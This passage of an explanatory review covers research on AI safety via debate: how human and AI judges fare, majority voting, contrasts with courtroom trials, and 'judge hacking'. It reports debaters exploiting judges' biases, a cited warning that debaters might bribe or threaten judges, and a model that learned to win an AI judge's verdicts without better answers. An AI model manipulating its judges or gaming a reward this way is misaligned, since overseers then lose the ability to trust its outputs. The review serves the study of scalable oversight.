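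Neither study shows that the exchange of rebuttals caused the difference, because a debate also gives the judge the case for both answers, which a consultancy doesn't. Showing some people two one-sided cases with no rebuttals could separate these effects, but neither study included such a group.

### Pooling several judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups judge debates better than individuals. Using answers they had already collected, they formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. With a simple majority vote, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by each person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

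The advantage of weighting comes down to two groups, 47 right instead of 45, so it could be chance. The benefit of voting itself is what simple probability predicts. If three people each have a chance p of being right and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

In the experiments that supplied the votes, about 59% of participants were right after reading a debate. For p = 0.59 the formula gives 63%, close to the 62.5% observed. For p = 0.41 it gives 37%, which is worse than one person judging alone, so a panel helps only if the debate brings its members' accuracy above 50%.

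Unlike voting, group discussion did not improve judges' accuracy. In one experiment, small groups discussed the debate online for three to ten minutes, and accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% while confidence rose from 66 to 71. Deliberation had helped the mock juries that heard about flawed research, but those juries had half an hour and had to agree on a verdict.

### Why weaker AI judges did not gain

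If AI systems could judge debates, people would not have to read them. Carro and colleagues gave the debates to eight models, with these results:

| AI judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
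| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only GPT-5.2's rise and Gemma's fall were statistically significant. The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, probably from their training data, so a debate could add little and could lead them to switch to wrong answers. The human judges knew fewer of the answers, so a debate could help them more.

The researchers also tried to give the models false beliefs by instructing them to hold a particular view. Debate then often strengthened the view instead of correcting it. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it had a false belief and rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when it had a true one. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro did improve under these conditions. The instructions told the models both to keep the assigned view and to revise it if the arguments were good enough, so some of the strengthening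 may be obedience.

The three smallest models favoured whichever argument came first. Without an assigned belief, Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the correct side came first and 27.3% when it came second.

AI judges can also fail to use a good rebuttal. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates on logic problems in which their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had picked the wrong side. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), AI judges erred mostly by accepting wrong answers, which accounted for at least 70% of errors in 14 of the 20 combinations analysed.

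In Rahman and colleagues' study, however, every type of AI judge did better with debate than with consultancy. GPT-4o reached 78.5% when it played a person with a given background and set of beliefs and the debaters knew whom it was playing.

### How a debate differs from a trial

Michael and colleagues compare debate to adversarial litigation, where a "zealous advocate" for each side tries to win by any means the rules allow. But trials have protections that AI debates mostly lack.

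| | Trial | AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks the questions | The opposing lawyer, who can press a witness for an answer | The opponent raises objections, and in some formats the judge can ask questions |
| Penalty for lying | A witness under oath can face prosecution | Usually only the risk of losing the debate |
| Access to documents | Each side can demand records from the other | The judge usually sees only what the debaters choose to present |
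| Screening | A trial judge can exclude unreliable evidence | Usually nobody removes a false claim |
| Resources | Often unequal, especially in criminal cases | Equal if both debaters are copies of one model |

AI debaters both argue their case and supply the facts, while in court the facts come from witnesses. In one of Carro and colleagues' debates, the honest side pointed out that Concorde had carried paying passengers, and the other side insisted that supersonic airliners had never worked. A judge who had never heard of Concorde could rely only on what the two systems said, whereas a lawyer in court could have produced a timetable or questioned a pilot.

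A witness can also concede a point, as the forensic dentist did when he admitted that his interpretation was subjective. Carro and colleagues required each debater to defend its assigned position, partly because models trained to be truthful might otherwise start agreeing with each other. Their judges therefore could not hear a dishonest debater admit that its opponent was right, which is the most useful thing it might say.

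Some of these protections would be easy to add. Debaters in the hidden-text experiments could use verified quotations, so the judge knew the words appeared in the text. Michael and colleagues also expect that a rule for judges to penalise exposed lies will become more useful as debaters improve. Letting each side demand the other's records would be harder, because a debater has no file of earlier drafts or instructions like the ChatGPT logs that embarrassed 3M's expert. Someone would have to keep such a file and let the other side search it.

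### Debaters who exploit the judge's errors

Random mistakes by a judge make debate less reliable but favour neither side. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous, because a system trained to win can learn what they are. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, warned that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge, or try to influence the judge with bribes or threats. The judge would only have to believe that the debater could carry them out. Researchers now call exploiting such weaknesses "judge hacking". Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list biased judgement as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI.

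Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether biases sway judges, using debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In some debates, one side padded its case, used needless jargon or relied on fallacies. People's verdicts moved towards that side whether or not it was right, and the order of speaking also affected verdicts. However, the researchers left the other side's speeches unchanged, so it had little chance to defend itself. A real debater could have pointed out the trick, which might have helped, since participants who correctly identified the slanted side chose it less often.

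An honest debater can use the same tricks, so a judge's preference for long arguments does not necessarily favour the false answer. Errors are more serious when they favour a particular wrong answer, as a common misconception does. In Carro and colleagues' study, most people who started with a false general belief still chose the wrong answer after hearing the truth defended.

One proposal is to use a panel of varied judges, since a trick that works on one may fail on another. Carro and colleagues tried this with AI judges. After seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, their accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In mixed panels of seven, with different models playing people of different backgrounds, it rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. In the uniform panels, judges in a minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, these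 rates were 11.1% and 27.8%. The panels differed in both models and personas, so it's unclear which kind of variety helped, and the researchers did not test voting in mixed panels.

A varied panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three AI judges was right 89.61% of the time, just 0.06 percentage points better than the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. People share mistakes too, so if nearly everyone finds the first speaker more convincing, adding people to the panel won't help.

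Training could make debaters better at exploiting judges, or it could make exploitation harder by rewarding each debater for exposing the other's attempts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained models on mathematics problems using an AI judge's verdicts as the reward. A model trained alone learned to get better verdicts without a matching improvement in its answers, and training by debate reduced this problem. But mathematics has answers that researchers can check, and the judge was not a person. The debaters in the two human studies weren't specially trained to persuade their judges, so those results can't show how well people, alone or in panels, would resist debaters that were.
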